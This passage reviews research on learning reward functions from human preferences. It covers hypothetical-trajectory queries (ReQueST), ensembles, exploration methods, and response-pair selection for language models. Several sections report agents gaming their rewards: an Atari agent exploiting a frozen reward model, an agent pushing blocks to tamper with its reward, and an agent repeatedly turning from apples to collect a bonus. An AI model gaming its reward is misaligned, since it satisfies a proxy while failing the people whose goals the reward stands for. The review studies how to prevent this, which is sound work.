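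With a few well-chosen features, the designer's formulas cover many behaviours the rater never sees. A rater in the driving study who sees only near misses can still teach the system the weight on the collision feature, and the formula then makes a crash about twice as bad as a pass at a gap of 0.5. But this ratio is fixed, so a rater who thinks a crash is a hundred times worse cannot correct it through their answers.

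New starting states can cause problems even for simple reward functions. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) points out that information gain does not account for which trajectories a system will encounter in a new domain. The system can therefore ask questions that are poorly suited to that domain.

Collecting more answers during training can correct some of the reward model's errors, since the rater will see the policy exploiting them. Without new answers, nothing stops the exploitation. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent. The agent's predicted reward rose while its real game score collapsed. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that even with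 new answers, errors may be hard to correct once the policy stops producing varied behaviour. And if the behaviour is unsafe, waiting for a real robot to demonstrate it defeats the purpose of training the robot to avoid it.

### Four kinds of hypothetical behaviour

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) deal with this in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* by showing the rater imagined trajectories, including bad ones, before the agent acts. They call the method reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation (ReQueST).

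ReQueST first learns a generative model of the environment. It has one part that proposes starting states and a dynamics model that predicts what happens after each action. The training data can be random trajectories or safe demonstrations by an expert. ReQueST then optimises imagined trajectories, asks the user to label them, and trains an ensemble of reward networks on the labels. It repeats these steps until the user is satisfied with the reward model, before an agent acts in the real environment.

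Each round produces trajectories for four separate aims. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019), DeepMind's announcement of the method, gives examples from Car Racing, a video game in which a car must cover as much road as possible and stay off the grass.

| Aim | Purpose | Example from a fully trained reward model |
|---|---|---|
| High predicted reward | Find behaviour that the model overrates | The car follows the road round a bend |
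| Low predicted reward | Collect examples of unsafe states | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
| High uncertainty | Get labels where the networks disagree | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| Novelty | Cover a wide range of states | The car stays still |

The first aim resembles the procedure in the driving and landing studies, which also shows the best behaviour for a learned reward function. The other three add behaviour that this procedure might never produce. Summing all four aims into one score would not work because the terms for high and low predicted reward would cancel out.

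### Trading informativeness against realism

For each aim, ReQueST looks for the trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau).$$

Here $J$ is the acquisition function for that aim, and $p(\tau)$ is the trajectory's probability under the generative model. The weight $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much realism counts. Suppose trajectory X scores 6 on uncertainty and has a log-probability of −30, while trajectory Y scores 4 and has a log-probability of −5. The system shows X if $6 - 30\lambda > 4 - 5\lambda$, which holds when $\lambda$ is below 0.08, and it shows Y when $\lambda$ is above 0.08.

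At $\lambda = 0$, only informativeness counts, so the optimiser can produce a car that jumps across the map between frames, or images that don't resemble a road at all. The networks' predictions for such a trajectory may differ widely, but a person's label for it would mean little. When $\lambda$ is very large, the probability term dominates, and the system shows only trajectories that are highly likely under the model, even if their labels would provide almost no information.

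Leike and Reddy report that the best balance differed between domains. One reason may be that some impossible trajectories are still easy to label. For example, if a dot on a map makes an impossible jump into a trap, a person can still see that it is in the trap.

*Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2024) takes this further. It asks a language model to generate a trajectory better than both in a pair, and trains the reward model to prefer the generated one. The paper reports that these trajectories helped even when they were physically impossible. It assumes that reward depends only on the current state, so an impossible jump between two states needn't distort the reward learned for either. But no person had to watch these trajectories, because the system assigned the preference automatically.

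*PRIMT* (2025) puts more emphasis on realism by having language models generate trajectories through program code, which makes them more physically feasible than trajectories written directly as lists of numbers. It also takes a preferred trajectory and changes as few steps as possible to reverse the preference. Such edits could be a good way to produce bad behaviour for human raters, since two drives that match until one car fails to brake are easy to compare. *PRIMT* uses automated feedback, so its results don't test this with human raters.

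### Tests with simulated users

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with programs in place of people. In the first task, an agent moved around a square with a goal region near the lower left corner and a trap near the upper right. The agent started in the lower left corner during training but in the upper right during the test, where it had to get round the trap.

The two baselines were random trajectories and trajectories that maximised the predicted reward. When methods collect data by running an agent in the training environment, the agent tends to reach the goal immediately and then stop exploring, so these methods never learn about the trap. ReQueST could synthesise trajectories in and around it.

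According to Leike and Reddy's charts, ReQueST's success rate in the test environment was mostly between 60% and 80%, while the baselines stayed near zero. Its crash rate fell from about 90% to almost zero as the number of queries grew, compared with 70% to 90% for the baselines. In most of the remaining failures, therefore, the agent avoided the trap but didn't reach the goal.

In Car Racing, where the system worked from images, ReQueST's reward peaked near 1,700, while the baselines stayed below 1,000. The experiments also showed that the system could learn to recognise unsafe states without visiting them, and that the user's labels could correct an exploitable reward model before the agent acted.

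Reddy and colleagues deliberately changed the starting position in the navigation task, which favours a method that covers a wide range of states. Labels for unfamiliar states are less useful if the agent is unlikely to reach those states, so the result may overstate the benefit of such a method for an agent that always starts in the same place.

They also removed some of the four aims to see which ones mattered. The answer depended on the domain and on how much data the system already had, so no single aim is always the best use of a query. The dependence on data makes sense for the aim of low predicted reward, because before the system has any labels, the behaviour it scores lowest may be harmless. It can't reliably find unsafe states until it has learned something about them.

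The simulated users labelled each step of a trajectory as good, neutral or unsafe, instead of comparing two trajectories. This format suits deliberately bad behaviour because users can label two crashes as unsafe, whereas comparing them would show only which is worse.

If a comparison-based system paired each crash with a sensible drive, it would learn that the crash is worse but not how much worse. If the sensible drive's reward is 3 higher than the crash's, the Bradley-Terry model gives it about a 62% chance of winning ten comparisons in a row. If its reward is 10 higher, that chance is almost 100%. Ten straight wins therefore barely distinguish the two cases. To learn how bad the crash is, the system would also have to compare it with other serious failures.

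### A test with people in a 3D world

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with real people. The agent saw a small arena from a first-person view and had to eat three apples, one behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version, the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge. In the other, the distance between two red blocks set the agent's reward. The agent had to avoid the blocks but could tamper with its reward by pushing them.

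To train the dynamics model, 20 contractors each spent eight hours exploring the arena. They produced 15,000 trajectories, or about 10 million frames. The researchers told them to look at everything from many angles and to stay away from the edge or the blocks. Eating apples was not the main objective.

Another contractor then judged imagined 50-frame clips by drawing a curve with the mouse to show how well the agent was doing at each moment. The instructions set a scale from −10 to 10, with the curve at 0 if no apple was visible, 2.5 if an apple was far away, and 10 only if it was very close. The curve had to drop straight to −10 as soon as the agent got too close to the edge or a block.

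The first 500 clips came from random actions and took eight hours to judge. The system trained a reward model on the resulting curves and then made another 200 clips, half optimised for high predicted reward and half for low. These took two more hours to judge. Rahtz and colleagues didn't optimise clips for uncertainty or novelty. Their optimiser adjusted only the actions, and the dynamics model produced the frames, so they needed no $\lambda$ to keep the trajectories realistic.

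Most of the 170 total hours of work were therefore for the dynamics model. The time per curve is less certain. Rahtz and colleagues report about 90 seconds, but at that rate 700 curves would take 17.5 hours instead of the ten they report.

In the arena with cliff edges, agents fell 3 to 20 times less often during training with ReQueST than with standard reinforcement learning. All the falls during ReQueST's training were mistakes by contractors as they explored. The agent trained with ReQueST ate two of the three apples on average, while an agent moving at random ate one and fell off in about half its episodes. An agent trained by standard reinforcement learning with the true reward ate all three, but even in the best case it fell off more than 900 times before it learned not to. In the arena with blocks, the standard agent learned to tamper with its reward, and only ReQueST produced an agent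 that could do the task.

When the researchers also removed every trajectory with an unsafe state from the dynamics model's training data, the agent was about as safe as before. The system could therefore learn to avoid falls without examples of them, though it did need examples of the agent approaching the edge. Rahtz and colleagues point out that some dangers have no such warning signs. For example, a porcelain cup held by a robot above a stone floor is safe until the gripper opens.

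Good behaviour can be missing from the data too. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple. When the researchers replaced the curves with simple labels for good, neutral and unsafe moments, the agent ate barely one apple per episode. The curves worked better because they also gave credit for getting closer to an apple.

This experiment shows that the whole method can work with human feedback, but it doesn't isolate the effect of deliberately bad clips, because Rahtz and colleagues didn't test a reward model trained on the same number of clips with no deliberately bad ones. Performance levelled off after about 250 curves, which came from a mixture of random and optimised clips.

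The imagined clips also remained hard to judge. Apples shimmered in and out of view, and long scenes sometimes became a jumble of colours. The instructions were to draw the curve at 0 if a clip was too blurry to follow. This records an unreadable moment as neutral, while a "can't tell" option would leave it out of the data. The work was also monotonous, and during one round the contractors reported mild motion sickness from interface delays.

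The curves rewarded the agent for being near an apple, so the researchers added a bonus for eating it, without having human raters assess the bonus. The bonus was given if the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, so the agent sometimes earned it by walking up to an apple, turning sharply away, and repeating this. Showing a rater the behaviour that scored highest under the complete reward, including the bonus, could have revealed this problem before the agent acted.

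### How to mix the trajectories

These results suggest a practical rule, though none of the experiments tested it directly. For a reward function with a few well-chosen features, nearly all the queries can show solved trajectories. The designer should check that each safety-related feature has varied between the trajectories in at least some queries. If a feature hasn't varied, the system can add a trajectory that fails on that feature, or the designer can set its weight by hand.

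A neural reward model needs a broader mixture. A reasonable starting point is half the queries for behaviour with high predicted reward, a quarter for behaviour with low predicted reward, and a quarter for uncertain or unfamiliar behaviour. If the rater makes comparisons, each bad trajectory should appear beside a sensible one from the same starting state. Occasionally, the rater should compare two failures to show which is worse. The starting states should include those the agent will face after training. Otherwise the reward model may miss a danger there, as the baselines missed the trap in the navigation task.

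The share of bad trajectories can shrink once the reward model correctly predicts the rater's answers about new ones. It should rise again if the agent moves to a new environment. Language models need similar checks. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) added about 1,000 pairs containing poor but highly scored responses to the training data, and could then train a language model for three times as many steps without reward hacking.

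Before the agent acts in the real environment, the system should solve for the best behaviour under the final reward function from many starting states and show the resulting behaviour to the rater. If the rater objects to any of it, the reward function isn't ready to use.

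## Adapting the method to neural reward models

The landing and driving studies had only a few weights to learn, and the landing study took at most 15 seconds to compute a query. A neural reward model is useful when nobody can list the right features, as with the gait of a four-legged robot, but it makes both steps much harder. One typical reward network, from *PB²*, has three hidden layers of 256 units, which gives it more than 130,000 weights. There is no formula for the belief over those weights, and the random walk used to sample three or four weights is impractical for this many.

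Finding the best behaviour for a reward function also takes far more computation. In the same paper's experiments with simulated robots, each run lasts 500,000 steps. Training two new policies for that long for each of 100 queries would take 100 million steps, and the rater would have to wait for two training runs before every query.

Training one policy on the whole belief doesn't solve this problem. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that standard policy updates over a distribution of reward functions often lead to average, unspecialised behaviour. Hwang and colleagues got varied behaviour from one policy by giving it the reward weights as an input, but they had only five weights. Researchers have therefore replaced parts of the procedure with substitutes that need less computation, each of which keeps only some of the benefits.

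### A few networks in place of a belief

The usual substitute for the belief is a reward ensemble, which is several networks trained on the same answers from different random starting weights. The networks tend to predict similar rewards for behaviour like what the rater has judged. Their predictions can differ on other behaviour, so the size of the difference is a rough measure of uncertainty. The system samples a reward function by picking one of the networks.

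Ensembles commonly have three networks, and three samples approximate a belief very coarsely. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) score a query by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of networks that prefer the first trajectory. With three networks, this score can only be 0 or 2/9. They also test information gain, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Entropy measures unpredictability, and is 1 bit for a fair coin. The next table gives both scores for three invented queries, along with the range of the predictions.

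| Chance that the first trajectory wins, by network | $p(1-p)$ | Information gain (bits) | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48, 0.52, 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.002 | 0.07 |
| 0.10, 0.60, 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| 0.70, 0.85, 0.95 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

In the first query, all three networks predict a probability close to 50%, so an answer would provide little information. In the second, their predictions differ widely, so any answer will be strong evidence against at least one of them. The other two scores can distinguish these queries, but counting votes can't.

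Ensembles have a mixed record at choosing queries. On a four-legged walking task in the B-Pref benchmark, Lee and colleagues found that choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement beat random choice, even though the simulated rater judged more of those pairs to be ties. Choosing pairs to cover as many kinds of behaviour as possible did no better than random choice. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) points out that elaborate selection schemes often beat random choice only slightly.

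A newer alternative is to learn a probability distribution over a subspace of the network's parameters and draw any number of reward functions from it. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) drew 100 in its main experiments, compared with five for the ensemble. This method still predicted test preferences best when every method had only five, so the number of samples doesn't fully explain its advantage. However, the comparison doesn't test whether the sampled networks lead to different behaviour.

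### Better behaviour before the first query

The simplest way to improve the queries is to improve the pool of behaviour they come from. PEBBLE does this by training the agent to explore before the first question. For each state $s$, the system finds the $k$th nearest state among all those the agent has visited, written $s^k$, and pays a reward of

$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^k \rVert.$$

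If that neighbour is 2 units away, the reward is 0.7, and if it is 0.1 units away, the reward is −2.3. The system then divides the reward by a running estimate of the rewards' standard deviation to keep their scale steady. As the agent keeps returning to a region, the neighbours get closer and the reward there falls, which pushes the agent to go elsewhere.

Lee and colleagues also reduce the amount of new experience the agent needs to optimise each new reward function. The agent stores its past experience along with the rewards it received, and those rewards become outdated when the reward model changes. PEBBLE recalculates all of them after every update, so the agent can learn from old experience under the new reward function.

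Because the reward measures distance between lists of numbers such as joint angles, a robot can score well by getting into odd positions on the floor. A rater who wants the robot to walk may find these positions little easier to judge than flailing.

The clips that raters compare can also come from recorded behaviour. Shin, Dragan and Brown's method, offline preference-based reward learning (OPRL), cuts short clips from an existing dataset, collects a rater's preferences between pairs of them, and trains the reward model on those preferences. It then uses the learned rewards to train a policy on the same dataset. Because the agent never has to act in the environment during learning, the method is attractive when trial and error would be dangerous.

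The dataset doesn't have to contain the behaviour the rater wants. In one test, the recordings showed a simulated ball travelling between random points in an open area. A person preferred clips in which the ball moved anticlockwise, and the final policy circled the area continuously, although no recording contained a full circuit. In another test, the data came from a randomly controlled cart with a pole attached. The pole was balanced and in view for an average of 23 out of 200 steps in the recordings, and for 111 under the learned policy.

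These two datasets would look very different to a rater. The ball in each clip is heading somewhere, so the clip makes sense even though the destination is irrelevant, whereas the randomly controlled cart moves without a goal. Recording behaviour makes it safe to reuse, but how sensible the clips are depends on how the behaviour was produced.

Shin and colleagues compared ensembles with dropout, which turns off random parts of a single network to get a different prediction on each pass. They tested both on five tasks, using a program that answered the comparisons according to the true reward. The scores below are averages over three runs, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and one trained on the true reward scores 100.

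| Task | Random queries | Ensemble disagreement | Dropout disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 88.0 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 52.6 |
| Running robot | 96.1 | 113.7 | 84.4 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 86.2 |
| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | 48.5 |

Ensemble disagreement beat random queries on four of the five tasks, while dropout disagreement did worse than random queries on four. According to the paper's discussion, ensemble disagreement beat random queries on all five, but the paper's results for merging traffic contradict this. The small maze needed only 15 queries.

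To choose tasks for this kind of test, Shin and colleagues first replaced the true reward with a constant and found that scores on many standard offline benchmarks barely changed. On one hopping-robot dataset, the policy scored 1,193 with a constant reward and 1,152 with the true one. If the recordings are mostly good, the agent can do well by imitating them, so a high score doesn't show that the reward model is good. Shin and colleagues therefore chose their five tasks from those where performance dropped substantially without a useful reward.

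Shin and colleagues also ran a pilot study with six people, who all taught the ball to circle. In the medium maze, ensemble disagreement led to a score of 122.6, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. Pooling everyone's answers worked better than using most individuals' answers alone. They suggest this was because each person had answered only 100 random queries, which left the system a small pool to choose from.

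### Planning inside a learned model

Better starting behaviour still isn't optimised for a sampled reward function. A system can get closer to that, without a training run for each query, by learning a model of the environment and using it to plan. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* calls this approach MoP-RL. Like ReQueST, MoP-RL shows the rater imagined behaviour, but it also uses the reward learned so far to control the agent throughout training.

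The planner uses the cross-entropy method, which works by repeated guessing.

1. Draw a set of action sequences from a bell curve, and predict where each would lead.
2. Score every predicted trajectory with the learned reward, plus a bonus for unfamiliar states.
3. Keep the best few, called the elites, and move the bell curve to fit them.
4. Repeat, then carry out the first action of the final plan and start planning again from the new state.

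Each round of the planner's search produces trajectories that it would normally discard. MoP-RL saves some of them at one random moment in each episode, which requires no extra planning. It takes the highest-scoring trajectories from the last round and weaker ones from earlier rounds. An ensemble then estimates the information gain of the possible pairs, and the rater sees the pairs with the highest estimates.

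The variety in these queries comes from good and bad attempts at much the same aim, whereas the driving study compared two good attempts at different aims. Comparing an elite with an early guess may reveal little about the trade-offs that the reward model still has to learn, and some early guesses will be close to random movement. An obvious change would be to run the planner once for each network in the ensemble and compare the final plans. Since planning needs no new policy, this should take far less computation than training a policy for each network, but Liu and colleagues didn't test it.

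They compared MoP-RL with PEBBLE. Both methods received the same number of answers from a program that made no mistakes and skipped pairs with similar rewards. In a simple maze with 60 queries, MoP-RL reached the goal every time after 30 training rollouts, while PEBBLE needed 200. With two demonstrations, MoP-RL needed 18. In an image-only version of the maze with 1,000 queries, MoP-RL succeeded in 25% of attempts, or 69% with ten demonstrations. PEBBLE never succeeded, even with about four times as many training rollouts.

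These counts leave out the trajectories collected beforehand. For the simple maze, MoP-RL collected 1,000 to learn a dynamics model and PEBBLE collected 150 for exploration, so the totals were 1,030 and 350. The dynamics model can be reused for people with different preferences, since it contains no reward. If PEBBLE also reuses its exploration, the two totals are equal at five users, and MoP-RL needs fewer trajectories from the sixth user on. If PEBBLE has to start from scratch for every user, MoP-RL needs fewer from the fourth user on.

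### Staying close to the current policy

Most systems with neural reward models train one policy continuously and take queries from its stored experience. Hu and colleagues argue that the usual ways of choosing these queries waste answers. Their example is a robot learning to pick up blocks. A system that looks for the most informative question might ask about behaviour that could harm people, and the answer would improve the reward model without helping the robot to grasp anything.

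They show the problem with an agent that has to cross a square area. Both random choice and ensemble disagreement often picked clips from places the current policy no longer went. The rater's answers made the reward model more accurate in those places, but the policy was learning from rewards elsewhere. Queries about recent behaviour led to better performance for the same number of answers.

Hu and colleagues' fix, query-policy alignment (QPA), takes very little code. It draws queries only from the most recent trajectories, which an existing implementation can do by shrinking the buffer that supplies them. It also trains the policy on a mixture of all past and recent experience, so the policy learns more from the states the rater has just judged. When they drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole buffer instead, performance on walking tasks fell.

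That result seems to conflict with the case for showing raters unfamiliar behaviour. But QPA keeps collecting raters' answers as the policy changes, so questions about a region can wait until the agent reaches it. This is acceptable as long as reaching the region does no damage.

Recency is only a rough guide to what the current policy does. A policy can return to something it did long ago, and its latest trajectories include random exploration. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DUO*, measure the match directly, by adding up the log-probabilities that the current policy $\pi$ gives to the actions in a trajectory:

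$$O(\tau) = \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The system subtracts the buffer's average score from each trajectory's score, divides by the standard deviation, and replaces negative results with zero. It then samples trajectories in proportion to the results. Suppose four trajectories have scores of −40, −50, −60 and −90, with an average of −60. The first two are 20 and 10 above the average, so the system picks them with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 and never picks the other two. Dividing by the standard deviation does not change these probabilities.

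DUO cuts the sampled trajectories into segments, pairs them at random, and drops every pair on which all the networks favour the same segment, such as the third query in the earlier table. It then ranks the remaining pairs by the interval between the highest and lowest predictions and keeps those with the widest interval. The second query, with an interval of 0.85, ranks far ahead of the first, with 0.07. Selecting for high entropy would favour the first, though a person may find it very hard to answer. Feng and colleagues use the interval because other measures of disagreement may need a large ensemble to be accurate.

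Finally, DUO removes redundant queries. It describes each pair of trajectories by the difference in predicted reward at every step, groups similar descriptions with a standard clustering method, and keeps the query closest to the centre of each group. Grouping by states, though simpler, could fill the batch with bad behaviour, because there are many different ways to behave badly. The number of groups depends on the data, so the number of questions may vary between sessions.

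Feng and colleagues tested DUO with simulated raters on three walking or running tasks and four robot-arm tasks. It generally did better than PEBBLE, QPA and three other methods with the same query budget, though QPA was slightly ahead on one running task. On the four-legged robot, DUO came close to an agent trained on the true reward. On a door-opening task, all the methods performed about equally well, but DUO used around 2,760 queries while the others used almost their entire budgets. Removing any one of DUO's three parts made the results worse.

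DUO spreads its queries over a longer period than the other methods, which could have given it an advantage. When the researchers gave the others a similar schedule on the four-legged robot, all of them improved, but DUO still did best. DUO also stayed ahead under most kinds of simulated human error, except that QPA did slightly better when the rater sometimes gave the wrong answer.

They also asked one person to teach the four-legged robot to stand and wave its right hind leg, using 150 queries with each method. The DUO agent did this in all ten evaluations, while the PEBBLE agent could hardly stand up. The difference is striking, but the ten evaluations tested a single trained agent, and the person already knew the task.

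Neither QPA nor DUO improves early behaviour, and later behaviour improves only because the policy does. At the start of training, the behaviour closest to the current policy is random movement, because that is what the policy produces. If the policy chooses uniformly among its actions, DUO's score doesn't distinguish between trajectories of the same length, since the policy gives every sequence of actions the same probability. Both methods build on PEBBLE and rely on its exploration phase for their first queries.

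### Training several policies at once

Later in training, a single policy causes the opposite problem. Once it has settled into one way of doing the task, its trajectories look alike, and the rater's answers are less reliable and less useful. In *PB²*, Driss, Davey and Akrour train several policies together and ask the rater to compare one policy's trajectories with another's. This is the closest of these methods to the original procedure, because every policy is trained to earn a high learned reward and some are also trained to differ from the others.

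Their system has three policies and one reward network. The first policy, called the anchor, simply maximises the learned reward. A second network, the discriminator, looks at a state and guesses which policy visited it. The other two policies maximise

$$r(s,a) + \lambda \log q(i \mid s),$$

where $q(i \mid s)$ is the discriminator's probability that policy $i$ was responsible. The constant $\lambda$ is 0.25 for walking and running tasks and 0.5 for navigation. If all three policies visit a state equally often, the logarithm is −1.10. If the discriminator is 95% sure of the right policy, it is −0.05. With $\lambda = 0.25$, being recognisable is therefore worth 0.26 per step, before the system rescales the bonus to keep it stable. That is a sizeable amount, since the learned reward can only range from −1 to 1.

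Being different is easy for a policy that ignores the task, so the bonus has a condition. A policy gets it only while its expected return $R_i$ satisfies

$$R_i \ge \alpha R_{\text{anchor}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.9.$$

A policy that falls below this threshold goes back to maximising the learned reward alone. After each set of answers, the system updates the reward network and copies the anchor's policy to the other two. It also turns off the bonus, typically for 5,000 steps, so that all three can adapt to the new reward before they separate again.

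Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change which policies pass the threshold, yet the rater's answers can't be used to detect the constant, because the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on differences in return. Suppose the anchor earns 100 over 1,000 steps and another policy earns 80, which is below the threshold of 90. If the reward network's output were 0.5 higher at every step, they would earn 600 and 580, and the second policy would pass the new threshold of 540. The rule also fails when the anchor's return is negative. If the anchor earns −100, the threshold is −90, so a policy has to beat the anchor to qualify. Measuring both returns relative to that of a random policy would avoid these problems, as long as all episodes have the same length.

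The bonus would be unnecessary if the ensemble represented the belief well. The system could give each policy a different reward network to follow, as in dueling posterior sampling, and the policies would separate on their own. Driss and colleagues tested this version, which they call naive posterior sampling, and found that the networks were nearly alike and the policies' paths overlapped much more than with the bonus. On the walking and running tasks, it performed very similarly to QPA, which follows a single reward function and has no mechanism for trying alternatives.

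The next table gives their navigation results, averaged over five runs. Higher scores are better, so the best score in the open area is the one closest to zero.

| Task | Answers | *PB²* | Naive posterior sampling | QPA | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open area | 4 | −211 | −321 | −406 | −324 |
| Open area | 6 | −141 | −168 | −285 | −156 |
| Open area | 8 | −179 | −214 | −235 | −196 |
| Open area | 10 | −127 | −116 | −112 | −165 |
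| Maze | 8 | 19 | 30 | 31 | 33 |
| Maze | 12 | 85 | 73 | 64 | 81 |
| Maze | 16 | 132 | 118 | 116 | 91 |
| Maze | 20 | 146 | 107 | 111 | 98 |

Driss and colleagues say that naive posterior sampling and QPA were close at every budget in the maze. But in the open area, posterior sampling did much better than QPA after four and six answers, so even a poor ensemble may help when answers are very scarce. They report that PB² beat QPA by up to 50% in the open area, but it led posterior sampling by at most 34% and was behind both methods after ten answers. The results also varied widely between runs. With six answers, for example, PB² and PEBBLE were 15 points apart, and both had standard deviations above 40.

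One run in the maze shows how the extra policies can help. PB² and QPA began with the same four answers, which led both towards a poor area in the upper left. QPA's one policy was still there after 20 answers. In PB², one of the three policies found a better route by the twelfth answer. The rater could then compare that route with the other policies' behaviour, and all three policies were following it by the sixteenth answer.

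PB² had a larger advantage when the rater was unreliable. In the walking and running tasks, the simulated rater answered at random whenever the returns of the two segments were within a set percentage of each other. Without these random answers, PB² and QPA did about equally well. When the margin was 10%, PB² reached a return of about 750 on a two-legged walking task, compared with about 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE. These are averages of ten runs, and the walking task used only 100 answers.

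This simulated rater is a plausible stand-in for a person who struggles with close calls, but how randomly it answers depends on the segments' rewards, not on how they look. It would choose at random between two very different gaits with the same true return. A person might clearly prefer one, or might see the difference and still not know which to choose. The experiments had no human raters, so they can't show how often either would happen.

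Three or four policies worked best. This fits the limit of ten queries between updates in the walking tasks. With three policies there are three pairs, and each gets about three queries, but with five policies there are ten pairs, and each gets only one. Copying the anchor's policy and using a moderate value of $\lambda$ also helped, but a very high value drew the policies away from the task.

### Checking for a collapsed ensemble

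Shin and colleagues report that different random starting weights were enough to produce a diverse ensemble. This seems to contradict the PB² result, but both findings may be right because they concern different uses of the ensemble. Networks can assign different rewards to enough recorded clips to identify useful questions, even if almost the same behaviour maximises reward under each network. Similarly, thousands of different weight vectors can lead a robot to take the same route. A system that shows the rater one policy per network therefore has to check that the policies themselves behave differently.

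Comparing the networks' predicted preferences on pairs the rater hasn't judged is a better test of whether they differ than comparing their raw rewards. Two networks whose raw rewards differ by a constant at every step predict the same choices between segments of equal length. If the predicted preferences are nearly the same, the networks may have collapsed into one. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025), the networks collapsed unless the training included a term to prevent it. The paper's system also tests each network on the rater's newest answers before retraining and resets the ones that do badly, partly to keep the ensemble varied.

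Networks should agree once they have learned what the rater wants, so agreement isn't always a fault. Checking their predictions against new answers can show whether they have learned it. If all the networks are 95% sure about each of the next 20 answers, they should get about 19 right. If they get only 13, they are overconfident, and the ensemble understates the remaining uncertainty about what the rater wants.

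Even when networks disagree in their predictions, they may not lead to different behaviour. One network may give the first segment a 70% chance of being preferred and another 95%, only because the second network's rewards are on a larger scale. The most direct check is to train a policy or plan a trajectory for each network from the same starting state, then score every resulting trajectory under every network. If each network scores the others' trajectories only slightly below its own, compared with how far below them it scores random movement, the networks reward the same behaviour.

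A discriminator like the one in PB² can provide a second check on whether the policies behave differently. The system can train it on some of the policies' trajectories and test it on others. With three policies, guessing gives 33% accuracy, so a score near that means the policies visit much the same states and a rater would probably have trouble telling them apart. The designer should still watch a few pairs, since a discriminator can detect differences in joint angle too slight for a person to notice.

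If the policies fail these checks, the system shouldn't send their trajectories to the rater yet. It can reset some of the networks and retrain them, or add an explicit bonus for being different. If the networks also predict the rater's new answers well, including those about unfamiliar behaviour, there may be little left to ask.

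## Choosing response pairs for language models

For a language model, the trajectory is a written response. Each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one, and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. The rater reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one.

There are far too many possible texts to search for the one that a sampled reward function scores highest, and training a new language model for every sampled reward function would take far too long. The usual substitute is best-of-$N$ selection, in which the language model writes $N$ responses and the system keeps the one that the reward function scores highest. Increasing $N$ gives the reward function more influence over the result and moves it further from what the model would normally write.

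Raters seldom see nonsense from a pretrained language model because, unlike an untrained robot, which flails, it writes fluently from the first query. They are more likely to see two mediocre responses, or two that are almost the same. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model must classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. Two of its responses were "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", so a rater would have no reason to prefer either one.

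### Double Thompson sampling

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) used posterior sampling to choose the response pair. They represented their belief about the reward with an epistemic neural network, which takes an index $z$ as input along with the prompt $x$ and the response $y$. Each value of $z$ gives a different plausible reward function $r(x,y \mid z)$, so drawing $z$ at random samples a reward function.

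In this version, the network is an ensemble of ten small networks, and $z$ is a number from 1 to 10 that selects one of them. All ten take the same internal representation from a frozen language model as input, so the large model processes each response only once. A penalty pulls each small network towards its own random starting weights, which keeps the ten from becoming too alike. Performance improved as the ensemble grew to about ten networks, then levelled off.

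The method for choosing a pair is double Thompson sampling, which dates from 2016.

1. The language model writes 100 responses to a prompt.
2. The system draws an index and picks the response that scores highest under that reward function.
3. It draws another index and picks that reward function's favourite.
4. If the two responses are the same, it repeats step 3. After 30 failed attempts, it picks the second response at random.

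Suppose six of the ten networks score response A highest, three score B highest and one scores C highest. The rater then compares A with B about 71% of the time, A with C 22% and B with C 8%. The other 97 responses almost never appear, because no network scores any of them highest. If all ten networks score A highest, the rater compares A with a random response. This agreement can mean that the system has learned what the rater wants, or that the ensemble has collapsed.

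Step 4 prevents the system from choosing the same response twice, but it can still choose two paraphrases. For example, "Positive." might score highest under one network and "Positive sentiment." under another.

### The 2024 results

Dwaracherla and colleagues compared double Thompson sampling with three alternatives. Passive exploration shows two ordinary responses from the language model. Boltzmann exploration uses a single reward network and favours responses with high predicted reward. Infomax picks the pair on which the ensemble's predicted preferences vary most.

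The responses came from Gemini Nano, a small Google model that did not change during the experiment. To test each method, the researchers used its reward model to pick the best of 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts, then measured how often the chosen response beat an ordinary one from Gemini Nano.

Double Thompson sampling did best. It needed about a tenth as many queries to match the performance that passive exploration reached after 30,000. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind, possibly because it kept selecting responses that earlier feedback had already shown were probably poor.

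One prompt shows how the ensemble helped. The simulated rater preferred one response to another 57.5% of the time. Both methods predicted the wrong preference at some point, but the ensemble's range of predictions still included the right one, so double Thompson sampling kept exploring and its prediction became correct. Boltzmann exploration had no measure of uncertainty, and its prediction stayed wrong.

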